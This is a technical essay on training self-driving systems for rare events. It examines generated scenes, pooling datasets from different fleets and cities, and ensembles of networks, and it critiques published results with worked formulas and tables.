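Mixing real and generated data can create a shortcut. Suppose every elephant in a training set comes from a generator, while nearly all the ordinary scenes come from real cameras. If the generated images share a slight flaw, the network can learn to brake for the flaw. It would then do well on a test set of generated elephants but might not brake for a real one. Generating many ordinary scenes with the same model makes this less likely, because the flaw then no longer predicts braking. Checking whether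 this worked still requires real images.

Scene graphs avoid part of the problem by discarding appearance, but they also omit anything the object detector misses, so a lane blocked by an undetected overturned lorry is represented as empty.

### How people behave in an emergency

A pedestrian who suddenly notices a car may stop, run or step back. If simulated pedestrians always get out of the way, a driving policy can learn to push through a crossing. If they never react, it can learn to stop for people who are waiting at the kerb. Developers need to know how real people behave at such moments to get the mixture of reactions right.

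Developers mostly have recordings of ordinary traffic. A traffic model trained on these recordings learns in detail how drivers follow one another and change lanes, but it sees few examples of how they react half a second before a crash. The lack of crash data that led developers to use simulation therefore also makes the simulation less reliable. ADV-0 penalizes its adversary for departing from ordinary traffic behaviour. This keeps the adversary from behaving absurdly, but it also discourages real behaviour to which the traffic model wrongly assigns almost no probability.

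World models have to predict behaviour as well as appearance, and they generate each moment from the one before. Zeng and Dong describe how errors accumulate over long sequences, much as a policy's own steering errors do. A generated cyclist might gradually change speed for no reason, or disappear behind a van and not reappear. A policy trained on enough of these sequences could learn such errors as normal cyclist behaviour.

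Simulated events can also be too frequent. A policy trained on a set of runs where 29% end in contact may treat every approaching car as a threat. Developers can correct for this by weighting each simulated case by p/q, where p is its probability on real roads and q is its probability in the simulator. They know q because they built the simulator, but p is often unknown for rare events.

### Someone has to ask for the elephant

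Akhauri and colleagues used a US government report that counts 336,000 crashes during lane changes and 237,000 caused by drivers running red lights. Such crashes are rare in any one car's recordings, but common enough nationally for an agency to describe and count them. A list based on crash statistics leaves out events too unusual to have a category.

With a world model, engineers no longer have to build each scene by hand. According to *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, they can create simulations from simple prompts and driving inputs. But they still have to think of a scene, such as a sofa on the road, before they can describe it in a prompt, just as they do before searching recordings for it.

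If developers left the prompt open, the generator would produce random driving. If it reproduced its training data faithfully, rare events would occur about as often in its output as in that data. To get an event that happens once in 10 million miles, developers would need to generate about 10 million miles. That might be cheaper than driving them, but somebody would still have to find the event among them.

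A scene generator's training data may contain no examples of a rare event. NVIDIA adapted its Cosmos models to driving with 20,000 hours of recordings. At an average of 30 mph, that is 600,000 miles, which would have about a 94% chance of containing no example of an event that occurs once every 10 million miles. The models' earlier training on other video may make up for a lack of elephants in the driving data, but probably not for a lack of examples of how a particular police force slows freeway traffic.

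Information theory sets a limit here. Let W stand for the facts about rare events on real roads, D for the data a generator learned from, and S for the scenes it produces. If the generator has no other source of information about W, then

$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Generated scenes can't reveal more about real roads than the data behind them did. They can still be useful, because a network may learn more easily from 14 versions of a scene than from one. Prompts, physical laws written into a simulator and general video all add information too. But if none of these sources contains anything about an event, a realistic version of it could appear only by luck, and developers would have no way of knowing that it was realistic.

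Generators can combine familiar things in new ways, including some that nobody had considered. An adversarial search can find some of these combinations without a prompt. ADV-0, for example, found movements of other vehicles that made the policy stall at an intersection without a collision. However, its designers let it control only the paths of other vehicles, so it could not have revealed that a policy drives into floodwater.

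Generated scenes can leave out a small detail that matters. In the Waymo crash, traffic hid a police officer from the car. Waymo's engineers knew that police direct traffic and could easily have written a prompt for such a scene. But if they had asked only for an officer directing traffic, they might have generated a thousand scenes with the officer in plain view, and the car could have handled them all correctly.

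## Does pooling datasets from different fleets and places fill the gaps?

A scene generator can't add facts about rare events that its sources lack, but another fleet may have recorded those events. For example, snow is rare in Phoenix but common in Oslo, and left-hand traffic and animals on the road are common in some companies' recordings but absent from those of other companies. Developers can pool such datasets and train a single model on all of them.

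How much weight a condition gets in the pool depends on the sizes of the datasets. If dataset i has nᵢ frames and a share sᵢ of them show snow, the pooled share is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Suppose a company in Arizona has 9 million frames, none with snow, and a Norwegian partner has 1 million frames, 20% of them with snow. Then 2% of the pooled frames show snow. If the partner has only 10,000 frames, 2,000 of them with snow, the share falls to about 0.02%.

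The company could instead draw half of every training batch from each dataset, which raises the share of snow to 10% in both cases. But with the small Norwegian dataset, each Norwegian frame would come up 900 times as often as a frame from Arizona. The network would train repeatedly on the same 2,000 snowy frames, perhaps all from a few drives.

Pooling helps less with events that are rare everywhere. Ten fleets that have each driven a million miles are together no more likely to have recorded such an event than one fleet that has driven 10 million.

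### Cars of the wrong size

Before pooling became common, researchers tested how well a model trained on one dataset works on another. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar-based car detector on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe by day and in clear weather. They tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On nearby, fully visible cars, it scored 11.9 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for the same detector trained on Waymo's data.

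The detector had found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. A detection counted only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than 70% of the volume they covered together. A box that is 20% too small in length and 10% too small in width and height fills only 65% of the true box, so it would not count. When the team replaced the predicted sizes with the true ones, the score rose to 77.1.

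Wang and colleagues then stretched the German cars in the training data, both the boxes and the laser points inside them, until their average size matched that of the American cars. Fine-tuning on these altered scenes raised the score to 53.3, closing a little over half of the gap. Fine-tuning on just ten labelled Waymo scenes gave a higher score, 70.9.

This is encouraging for differences that affect nearly every frame, such as car size, because the average size is easy to look up and ten scenes contain plenty of cars. It is less helpful for rare conditions such as flooded roads, which ten scenes will hardly ever include.

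### Sensors, clocks and labels

Sensors also differ between datasets. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam lidar, while Waymo's cars carry several lidars and record about ten times as many laser points on the average car they scan. Developers can make the scans more alike. In *UniFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on three datasets to estimate how each laser point moves from one scan to the next. During training, they randomly removed every other beam from the denser scans and shifted the points up or down to mimic sensors on taller or shorter vehicles.

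They also had to match the scan rates, because the nuScenes lidar scans 20 times a second and Waymo's scans 10 times. A car at 15 m/s moves 0.75 metres between scans in nuScenes and 1.5 metres in Waymo, so a network that learned speeds from one dataset would be wrong by a factor of two on the other. The team kept every other nuScenes scan to match Waymo's rate.

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converts several datasets for predicting where vehicles will go to a common format. Waymo's dataset gives one second of past movement, while Argoverse 2, a dataset from US cities, gives five. Map points are about half a metre apart in one dataset and a metre apart in another. *UniTraj* cuts all recordings to eight seconds, interpolates the maps, and drops information that some datasets lack, so the pooled models don't receive vehicle size, which only Waymo's data includes.

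Labels are harder to reconcile, because each dataset's creators chose their own categories. A bicycle in Waymo's data includes its rider, while in nuScenes it doesn't. *MSeg* (Lambert, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough attempt to reconcile labels, combined seven datasets that assign every pixel to a class, four of them from driving. The team reduced the datasets' 316 classes to 194 and paid online workers to reclassify more than 220,000 outlined objects, for instance to separate cyclists from other people. The reclassification took 1.34 years of working time.

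Most of the benefit came from the common list of classes. On six datasets outside the pool, a plain merge of the labels scored 33.1 out of 100, the common list 57.6, and the common list with reclassified objects 59.2. Part of the plain merge's low score reflects naming rather than what the network had learned, because it received no credit for a class whose name differed from the one in the test set. On two of the three driving datasets among the six, it was only about five or six points behind.

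Combining datasets under a shared list of labels can also remove rare classes. Mapillary, a worldwide collection of street scenes, labels potholes separately, but Lambert and colleagues merged them into "road" because the other driving datasets did not distinguish them. A network trained on the merged labels therefore learns to label potholes as road.

### The other side of the road

Even with identical sensors and labels, the correct behaviour can differ between places. Feng and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 samples from a single city and tested it in other cities. The model proposes six paths for a vehicle and gives each a probability. The error is the distance in metres between the vehicle's actual position after six seconds and the closest proposed endpoint, plus a penalty of up to 1 that is larger when the model gave that path a lower probability.

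A model trained in Pittsburgh had an error of 2.4 there and 3.5 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. One trained in Singapore had an error of 4.9 in Pittsburgh. Driving on different sides of the road can't fully explain the higher errors, because a model trained in Boston, where people also drive on the right, had an error of 4.1 in Pittsburgh.

The evidence on driving policies conflicts. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows a policy trained in Singapore keeping to the left in a simulated Boston, where one of its cars hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds. *TerraZero* (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which simulated cars practise with one another, without human recordings. A policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for one also trained on Singapore's maps.

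*TerraZero* attributes this to varying the simulated vehicles and rewarding progress along whatever road a car is on. Its policy apparently follows the lanes it is given, which works on either side of the road. A policy with only camera images must first infer which side the local traffic uses, and images of an empty road may contain few cues.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the situation

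Suppose the Arizona company wants the Norwegian partner's data because its own cars have never encountered snow. The partner recorded only in winter, with 32-beam lidars, while the company's cars have 64-beam lidars. In the pooled data, a sparse scan predicts slow, careful driving as reliably as snow does, and it is easier to detect. A network could therefore fit both datasets by slowing down for sparse scans instead of for snow. Tests on held-out recordings from either fleet would not reveal the problem, but an Arizona car using this network would drive too fast in snow because its scans are dense.

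In *HEAT*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined nuScenes with a tenth of Waymo's long-tail dataset and with NAVSIM, a planning benchmark recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. When they trained an ordinary end-to-end driving network on the pool, its internal features grouped the images by dataset and not by what the car was about to do. One clue that was very easy to learn was the presence of blank images. nuScenes has six camera views and the others have eight, so the team filled the two missing views in every nuScenes example with blank images, which appear in neither of the other datasets.

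Pooling also made driving worse. LAW, an existing model, scored 84.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM when trained on NAVSIM alone, but 72.3 when trained on all three datasets. This is another case of negative transfer, this time within a single training run.

HEAT counters it by organising training around the path that the human driver took:

1. The team trains a world model, which receives features of the current camera images together with the driver's path over the next few seconds, and predicts the features of the next images.
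2. It sorts the examples from all three datasets into 18 groups by path alone, so a left turn in Boston and one in Las Vegas can fall into the same group. For each group it averages the world model's image features into a prototype. It also averages features that combine image and path, and stores them in a memory.
3. It discards the world model and trains a new driving network from scratch. The network proposes a path, retrieves similar entries from the memory and uses them to correct the path.

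During the third stage, an extra loss pulls the features of each image towards the prototype of its group and away from the other 17:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(v,P_m)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{18} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(v,P_k)/\tau}}$$

Here v is a feature of the image, P_m is the prototype of the correct group, sim is the cosine similarity between two features, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates the groups. If a group contains images from all three datasets, an image's source dataset is little help in identifying its group, so the network has to learn features that relate to the path.

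HEAT scored 85.2 on NAVSIM, compared with 71.4 for the team's network trained on the same pool without the prototypes and memory. The average distance error fell from 0.90 to 0.35 metres on nuScenes and from 2.48 to 0.68 metres on Waymo's data. HEAT's features now grouped the images by path.

So the method recovers most of the performance lost through pooling. It is less clear whether pooling itself helped. The team's network scored 83.2 when trained on NAVSIM alone, two points below HEAT, but it also lacked the prototypes and memory. Cho and colleagues don't report a score for a network that had both and was trained only on NAVSIM, so the two points could come from the method rather than the other datasets. Another model in their comparison, World4Drive, reached 85.1 with NAVSIM alone.

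HEAT may also do little for rare conditions, because each prototype averages many images, almost all of them ordinary. Grouping by path could still help the network connect an unusual scene with a familiar response, since it puts a stop for a horse together with a stop for a red light. The team also used only a tenth of Waymo's dataset, so that it would not outweigh the other two. Waymo's engineers had selected the dataset's scenes for their rarity, so this left out most of the rare examples in the pool.

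### In the pool and left out

A model trained on pooled datasets can do well on all of them and still fail on a new one. If a company adds a partner's data to improve its existing service, it needs to know how the model does on the datasets it learned from. Researchers measure this by testing on recordings from those datasets that they kept out of training. A company about to open in a new city needs to know how the model does on a new dataset, which researchers measure by leaving one dataset out of training entirely and testing on it.

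HEAT provides only the first. Cho and colleagues leave entirely unseen domains to future work. In their baseline, the network trained only on NAVSIM was off by an average of about 6 metres on each of the other two datasets, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

The *UniTraj* results are easy to misread on this point. The table gives the errors of MTR, the largest of the three models Feng and colleagues tested.

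| Training data | Error on nuScenes | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000 trajectories) | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo (1.8 million) | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The pooled model is at least as good as any other in every column. Pooling improves results most on nuScenes, the smallest dataset, and not at all on Waymo's, which supplies about nine tenths of the pool. Feng and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied data improves generalisation. But the pool always includes the dataset they test on, so the bottom row doesn't show how the pooled model would do somewhere new. They could have tested this by training on two datasets and testing on the third.

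Size doesn't fully explain the differences between datasets. With 30,000 samples from each, the model trained on Waymo's data still transferred best, probably because that dataset has about twice the proportion of turns.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied pooling to planning in *UniPlanner*, using movement patterns from Waymo's and Lyft's data to guide a planner for nuPlan, the larger collection from which NAVSIM comes. They report improvements of 2% to 4% in simulated driving, again on the planner's own dataset. They argue that pooling works because vehicles move in remarkably similar ways everywhere, but left turns make up 28% of their Waymo trajectories and 9% of their Lyft trajectories. They also reduced some 3 million examples to 3,909 typical ones and deliberately removed outliers, which would have included any emergency manoeuvres.

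Two of the projects tested their models on datasets left out of training. On these, the *MSeg* model averaged 59.2, while the best network trained on just one of the seven datasets averaged 45.8. But the average includes indoor scenes and everyday objects, which a network trained only on streets can't handle. Pooling didn't help on KITTI, where the pooled model scored 67.0 and one trained on Mapillary alone scored 67.7. On WildDash, a collection of hazardous road scenes, pooling raised the score from 55.4 to 62.0. In one snowy scene, only the pooled model recognised the road, which the Mapillary model labelled as sky. WildDash is the most relevant of these tests to rare conditions, but its score is based on 70 images.

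The *UniFlow* networks improved on earlier results by 5.1% on Waymo's data and 35.2% on nuScenes, both part of the pooled training data. On two datasets outside the pool, one recorded from lorries on highways and one with a new type of lidar, they outperformed models built for those datasets by 30.1% and 22.5%. Li and colleagues think pooling works here because motion doesn't depend on how a dataset defines object classes such as bicycles. That seems right, and it means the result may not apply to tasks that need such definitions, or to deciding how a car should respond.

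### Roads the model remembers

A test on new recordings may still use roads that appear in the training data. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the recordings again so that the training and test areas did not overlap, and trained each model once on each split. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the version from the original split had often been trained on other recordings of the same places.

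The versions that had not been trained on the test places scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, while a model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5. DiffusionDrive was the worst affected, with a gap of 6.9 points where a training drive had passed in the same direction and only 0.7 elsewhere. Its share of complete failures, such as plans that leave the road, rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. HEAT's two-point gain on the same benchmark is smaller than these effects of memorising places.

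When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data, two models lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. An earlier study found no loss from leaving out Pittsburgh, but it used a different model and a different test. In that test, software redraws some scenes from new positions, so remembering a road might help less. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models, so the size of the effect outside NAVSIM is uncertain.

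In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) left out each nuPlan city in turn and fine-tuned a planner on the other three. The planner's open-loop error in the missing city fell, but its closed-loop driving got worse. The error was the largest sideways distance from the line of the lane in which the car started, so a car that never moves gets a perfect score. Two other methods in the study achieved low errors with useless plans that either hardly moved the car or barely changed from scene to scene. The closed-loop result matters more for a policy that has to drive in a new city.

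### Snow that only the partner has recorded

Neither kind of test directly measures what the company in Arizona needs to know, which is how well a model trained on the pool will work in snow on its own cars. The pool includes the company's cars and roads, but all the snow in it comes from another fleet. Leaving out a whole dataset changes the cars, roads and weather together, and the score is still an average dominated by ordinary driving.

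Some results by type of event indicate that examples from one fleet can help with another fleet's uncommon cases. Most nuScenes trajectories are straight and very few are U-turns, but the pooled data in *UniTraj* contains many more U-turns. Pooling reduced MTR's error on nuScenes from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns and from 5.17 to 2.10 for left U-turns. Before pooling any data, *UniFlow* found that a network trained on Waymo's recordings estimated the motion of fast objects in Argoverse 2 slightly better than one trained on Argoverse 2 itself, because Waymo had recorded more fast objects.

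But U-turns and fast cars are uncommon in some datasets but not in others, and they look much the same in all of them. In the hardest nuScenes scenes, where simply extrapolating a vehicle's motion misses its position by 50 to 100 metres, pooling reduced the error only from 4.25 to 4.20.

To test whether the partner's snow helps, the company could train one model on its own data, a second with the partner's snowy frames added, and a third with the same number of the partner's dry frames added instead. It would then test all three on snow recorded by its own cars. If only the second model did better than the first, the snow would be the likely reason. None of these studies makes this comparison for any rare condition. The test also requires some local snow, and the results with ten scenes in the United States suggest that a company with even a few labelled recordings of its own should try training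 on them too.

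## What does an ensemble add when its members learned from different data?

The company in Arizona and its Norwegian partner could each train a network on their own recordings instead of pooling them. The car could then run both networks as an ensemble, combining their outputs.

An ensemble's combined answer can be better than a typical member's because the members' errors partly cancel. Disagreement among the members can also serve as a warning. An ensemble that does one of these well can still do the other badly.

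### When errors cancel

Suppose three networks decide how hard a car should brake for a pedestrian on a motorway. The right answer is 8 m/s², and the networks answer 3, 6 and 9, which average 6. For M members with outputs hᵢ and average h̄, the squared error of the average satisfies

$$(\bar h-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(h_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(h_i-\bar h)^2$$

The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, which is 10 here. The second is their spread, which is 6, so the ensemble's squared error is 10 − 6 = 4. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) apply the same identity to classifiers' predicted probabilities.

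Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the averaged answer is never larger than the members' average squared error. It can still be larger than the best member's, as it is here, where the third network alone has a squared error of only 1. If all three networks answer 0, the spread is 0 and averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

A second formula shows how much the members' errors cancel. If each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation r, the error of the average has variance

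$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

Averaging five members leaves 84% of a single member's variance when the correlation between members is 0.8, and 36% when it is 0.2. Adding members reduces only the variance they don't share, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand networks leave about 80%.

Training the members on different datasets should lower r, but it may raise s² if each member has less data to learn from. In this example, the five weakly correlated members keep their advantage until the error variance of each reaches about 2.3 times that of the strongly correlated ones.

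The formula covers only how errors scatter around their average. If all the networks tend to brake 5 m/s² too weakly for pedestrians on motorways, the ensemble does too.

### What random starts can and cannot do

The usual way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times on the same dataset, each time from different random weights. If the dataset contains no pedestrians on motorways, every member is trained without examples of them.

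The simplified network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs shows what the random starts contribute. Because each training step only adds a multiple of a training input to the parameters, training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. If w₀ stands for the starting weights and P picks out that part, the trained network's output for a new input x is

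$$h(x)=h_0(x)+x^{\top}P\,w_0$$

where h₀ is the network that training would have produced from a start at zero. For a training input the last term is zero, so all the members agree. For an input that differs enough from all the training inputs, the last term is a random number that varies from member to member.

The members therefore disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so their disagreement is useful as a warning. But the last term comes entirely from random starting weights and contains no information about pedestrians. Averaging many members removes it and leaves h₀, which learned from the same incomplete data. Deep networks follow this pattern only roughly, but random starting weights can't supply the information missing from their training data either.

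An ensemble member trained on a different dataset may have learned from real examples of a condition missing from the other members' data. The ensemble can then produce the right answer, provided that combining the predictions doesn't discard that member's answer.

### Outvoting the informed member

Suppose three fleets each train one network, and each fleet's dataset omits some condition with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All three omit it in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. In the other 97.3%, at least one network has learned from examples of it. Yet a majority vote succeeds only if at least two networks have, and the probability of that is

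$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

In another 18.9% of cases, one network knows the right answer and the two others outvote it.

This assumes that a network's output is always correct if its dataset includes the condition and always wrong otherwise. It also assumes that the networks trained without the condition all produce the same wrong output, such as driving on. If their wrong outputs differed, there would be no majority, and the result would depend on how the software breaks ties.

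The outlook for a majority vote gets worse as the condition becomes rarer.

| Chance that a dataset omits the condition | One network is right | A majority of three is right | At least one of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 27.1% |

When most datasets omit a condition, a vote does worse than a single network. Voting therefore suits conditions that most fleets have recorded, but developers most need help with the conditions that most fleets have not recorded.

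Assuming that the datasets omit conditions independently is also optimistic, because all three companies might keep their cars in the depot during floods. If shared reasons like this remove 20% of conditions from all the datasets, and each dataset separately omits 12.5% of the rest, each still omits 30% in total. But the chance that at least one network is right falls from 97.3% to 79.8%. The chance that the majority vote is right hardly changes, at 76.6%.

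### Other ways to combine the answers

Averaging weakens the informed member's response. If one network brakes at 8 m/s² for the pedestrian and two don't brake, the average is about 2.7 m/s². From 45 mph, the car then needs 76 metres to stop instead of 25. Averaging paths can be worse. If one member steers left around a fallen scooter and another steers right, the average path goes straight into it.

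Choosing the most cautious answer works better here. If the car always follows the member that brakes hardest, it brakes properly for the pedestrian in 97.3% of cases. But it also acts on every member's false alarms. If three members have false alarms equally often but at different moments, the car makes three times as many needless stops as it would with one member. It also isn't always clear which plan is the most cautious. On a fast road with water ahead, both stopping and driving on could be dangerous.

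The remaining option is to learn which member to trust. In a mixture of experts, a selector g gives each member a weight that depends on the input:

$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}g_i(x)\,h_i(x),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}g_i(x)=1$$

Ideally, the selector would give the Norwegian network nearly all the weight in snow. But it has to learn this from examples, so it too has little to learn from when a condition is nearly absent from its training data. Like a network trained on pooled data, it might also respond to the partner's sparse lidar scans instead of to snow.

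### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned the old practice of combining networks into a popular way of estimating uncertainty. Their members share one architecture and one dataset and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. To predict a number, each member outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². With μ\* as the average of the means, the ensemble's variance is

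$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\mu_*)^2$$

The first part is the noise that the members predict. It would be large at an amber light, where some drivers brake and others continue, and more recordings would not reduce it. The second part is the spread of the members' predictions, which is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In a test with 20 training points, the spread of five networks trained on squared error estimated uncertainty less well than a method that also learned the noise.

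The team also tried giving the members different data by bagging, but performance got worse. In bagging, each member trains on N examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a dataset of N, so it sees only about 63% of the original examples. Members can therefore miss rare events. If the dataset contains a single frame of a pedestrian on a motorway, about 37% of the members never train on it. Bagging also can't add a condition that the dataset lacks.

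To test the warning, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. No digit is the correct answer for a letter, so a good ensemble should spread its probability over many digits. The ensemble spread its probability more widely as it gained members, and the spread grew much faster than with dropout, a less computationally intensive method that runs a single network several times with random parts switched off. Ensembles also became less confident about object photographs after training on house numbers, and about other ImageNet images after training on dogs.

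A single network misclassified 22.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. The gain levelled off quickly, as expected if the members' errors are strongly correlated.

A pedestrian on a motorway, however, is a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, not a new kind of object like a letter among digits. Abe and colleagues studied subtler shifts, such as new photographs of the same classes. They accept that ensembles outperform their individual members and are less overconfident than many other methods, but they question whether disagreement between members explains these advantages.

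They found that members disagree more on shifted images, but each member's own predictions are also less confident on those images. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which individual members were equally confident, disagreement was almost the same. They advise caution about treating disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone.

The team also plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on familiar ones for more than 200 single networks. Ensembles fell on the same line, so their accuracy on familiar images predicted their accuracy on shifted ones just as it did for single networks. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks matched one larger network, and both improved on a single small network on mostly the same images. Mixing architectures within an ensemble added no robustness either.

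This is a serious objection to the usual ensembles, but it doesn't settle the case of different datasets, because the members of each ensemble had learned to classify from the same images. A larger network might do everything that four networks trained without images of snow can do, but its size alone wouldn't enable it to recognize snow.

### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built an ensemble that chooses a driving plan without averaging paths. Each member k estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow plan y in scene x, written q_k(y|x). The planner then searches for the plan with the best combined score under one of two rules:

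$$y_{\text{worst}}=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x),\qquad y_{\text{average}}=\arg\max_y\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

The worst-member rule scores each plan by the lowest likelihood that any member assigns to it. The average rule averages all the members' scores. A further term favours plans that lead towards the destination.

The average rule and the worst-member rule can lead to different actions. In an invented example, a pedestrian crosses a motorway. Two uninformed members score driving on at −1 and braking at −5, while one informed member scores driving on at −6 and braking at −1. The car drives on under the average rule, because the average score is −2.7 for driving on and −3.7 for braking. It brakes under the worst-member rule, because the lowest score is −6 for driving on and −5 for braking.

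But if the uninformed members had given braking a score of −8, the worst-member rule would also have led the car to drive on. The lowest score marks the action least like the expert's driving, which may not be the most dangerous one. A network trained without examples of hard braking on a motorway may well assign it a very low probability, so a single uninformed member can prevent the ensemble from choosing the braking that would save the pedestrian.

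Filos and colleagues trained ensemble members with the same architecture from random initializations, using bootstrap samples of one dataset. The members all learned in one CARLA town and then drove on kinds of road that town lacks. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

| Rule | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
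| Single model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Most favourable member | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Average | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Worst member | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

Both proposed rules did better than the single model on all four tasks. Judging each plan by the most favourable score from any member worked especially badly at roundabouts. The differences are large, but each task had only 40 to 110 runs, and most runs at roundabouts still failed. On unusual turns, the average rule led to about 40% more infractions per kilometre than the single model, though the error margins are wide.

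The comparison doesn't include a single network as large as the whole ensemble, so some of the improvement may come from size. Keeping to the lane still works on a roundabout, even though the road shape is new, but many rare events require a different response.

### Disagreement as a warning

The same ensemble can give a warning. It computes the variance of the members' scores for the chosen plan:

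$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y\mid x)\right]$$

For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They report that disagreement among the ensemble's members was a useful sign of a coming crash, but a single model's score was not.

The system acts on the warning only above a threshold. The team sets this threshold to allow a chosen rate of missed warnings, which also determines the rate of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scene in 10,000 is heading for a crash, and that the warning catches 95% of these but also comes on in 1% of ordinary scenes. More than 99% of the warnings would then be false.

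In the adaptive version, the car asks an expert what to do when u exceeds the threshold, follows the answer and trains on it. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert helps only when the members disagree. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations. But the expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which is always available and answers at once. A driverless taxi at 45 mph has no such expert, so it would need a safe fallback, such as slowing down. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the adaptive version can forget earlier skills and needs many examples.

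### Ensembles of architectures, plans and adapters

Other driving systems described as ensembles or mixtures of experts combine very different kinds of components. *Beyond One Model Fits All* (Manjunatha and Tsiotras, 2023) uses three networks with different architectures and tasks, all trained on recordings from one CARLA town. The first learns to imitate the autopilot, the second to predict the next camera image, and the third to label the scene, estimate the distance to the car ahead and recognise the state of traffic lights. A fourth network merges their internal features and plans the path, so the system doesn't take a vote among the three or measure their disagreement.

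In a second town, the imitation network alone completed 74.6% of the route, with 41.3 infractions per kilometre. All three networks together completed 98.9%, with 26.5 infractions per kilometre. The imitation and scene-labelling networks without the third completed 96.2%, with 25.2 infractions per kilometre, so these two networks were enough for most of the improvement. The results are averages over fifteen runs of about 0.65 km each.

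Manjunatha and Tsiotras suggest that some of the gain may come from having more parameters, so it is again unclear whether one larger network would do as well. The labelling network also learned from extra labels, which can help a system make better use of the recorded scenes but can't supply scenes that nobody recorded.

SafePathNet is a single network that proposes ten plans. Pini, Perone and colleagues (2022) call it a mixture of experts in *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan*. The experts differ only in a small set of learned numbers that prompts the network for each plan. All learned from the same 270 hours of driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto. For each recorded scene, training improves the plan that best matches what the car did, also taking into account the probability the network gave that plan. As a result, the plans specialise, with some aggressive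 and others slow.

The network also learns the probability of each plan. The selector favours likely plans but penalises any that would hit another road user's predicted position, with a larger penalty for an earlier collision. In simulation, SafePathNet had 44 estimated contacts per 1,000 miles, about the same as the 42 for a learned planner with a rule-based fallback, but it braked uncomfortably 69 times over that distance, compared with 284. It also drove a car on public roads in Palo Alto.

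Pini and colleagues also tested the selector with and without its collision check. When the selector used only the learned probabilities, ten plans led to about 300 significant events per 1,000 miles, such as contacts, close calls and leaving the route, compared with 298 for a network with only one plan. Adding the collision check reduced the figure to 183, so in this test the extra plans helped only when something other than the learned probabilities could reject a bad plan. But the check relies on the car's perception and predictions, so a pedestrian the perception system misses affects none of the ten plans.

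*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses several LoRA adaptations of one base model, in the hope that each will correct different failures. The members can therefore differ in what they learned during fine-tuning, but they share the architecture and the base model's training.

The work bounds the ensemble's error and argues that the bound guarantees an improvement when members correct different failures. This claim seems too strong. The bound depends on the members' average training error and their divergence from a prior distribution, neither of which measures whether the members fail in different cases. Five members that all miss the same pedestrian could have the same bound as five that each miss a different one. The bound also assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases encountered in use.

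### Members from different fleets

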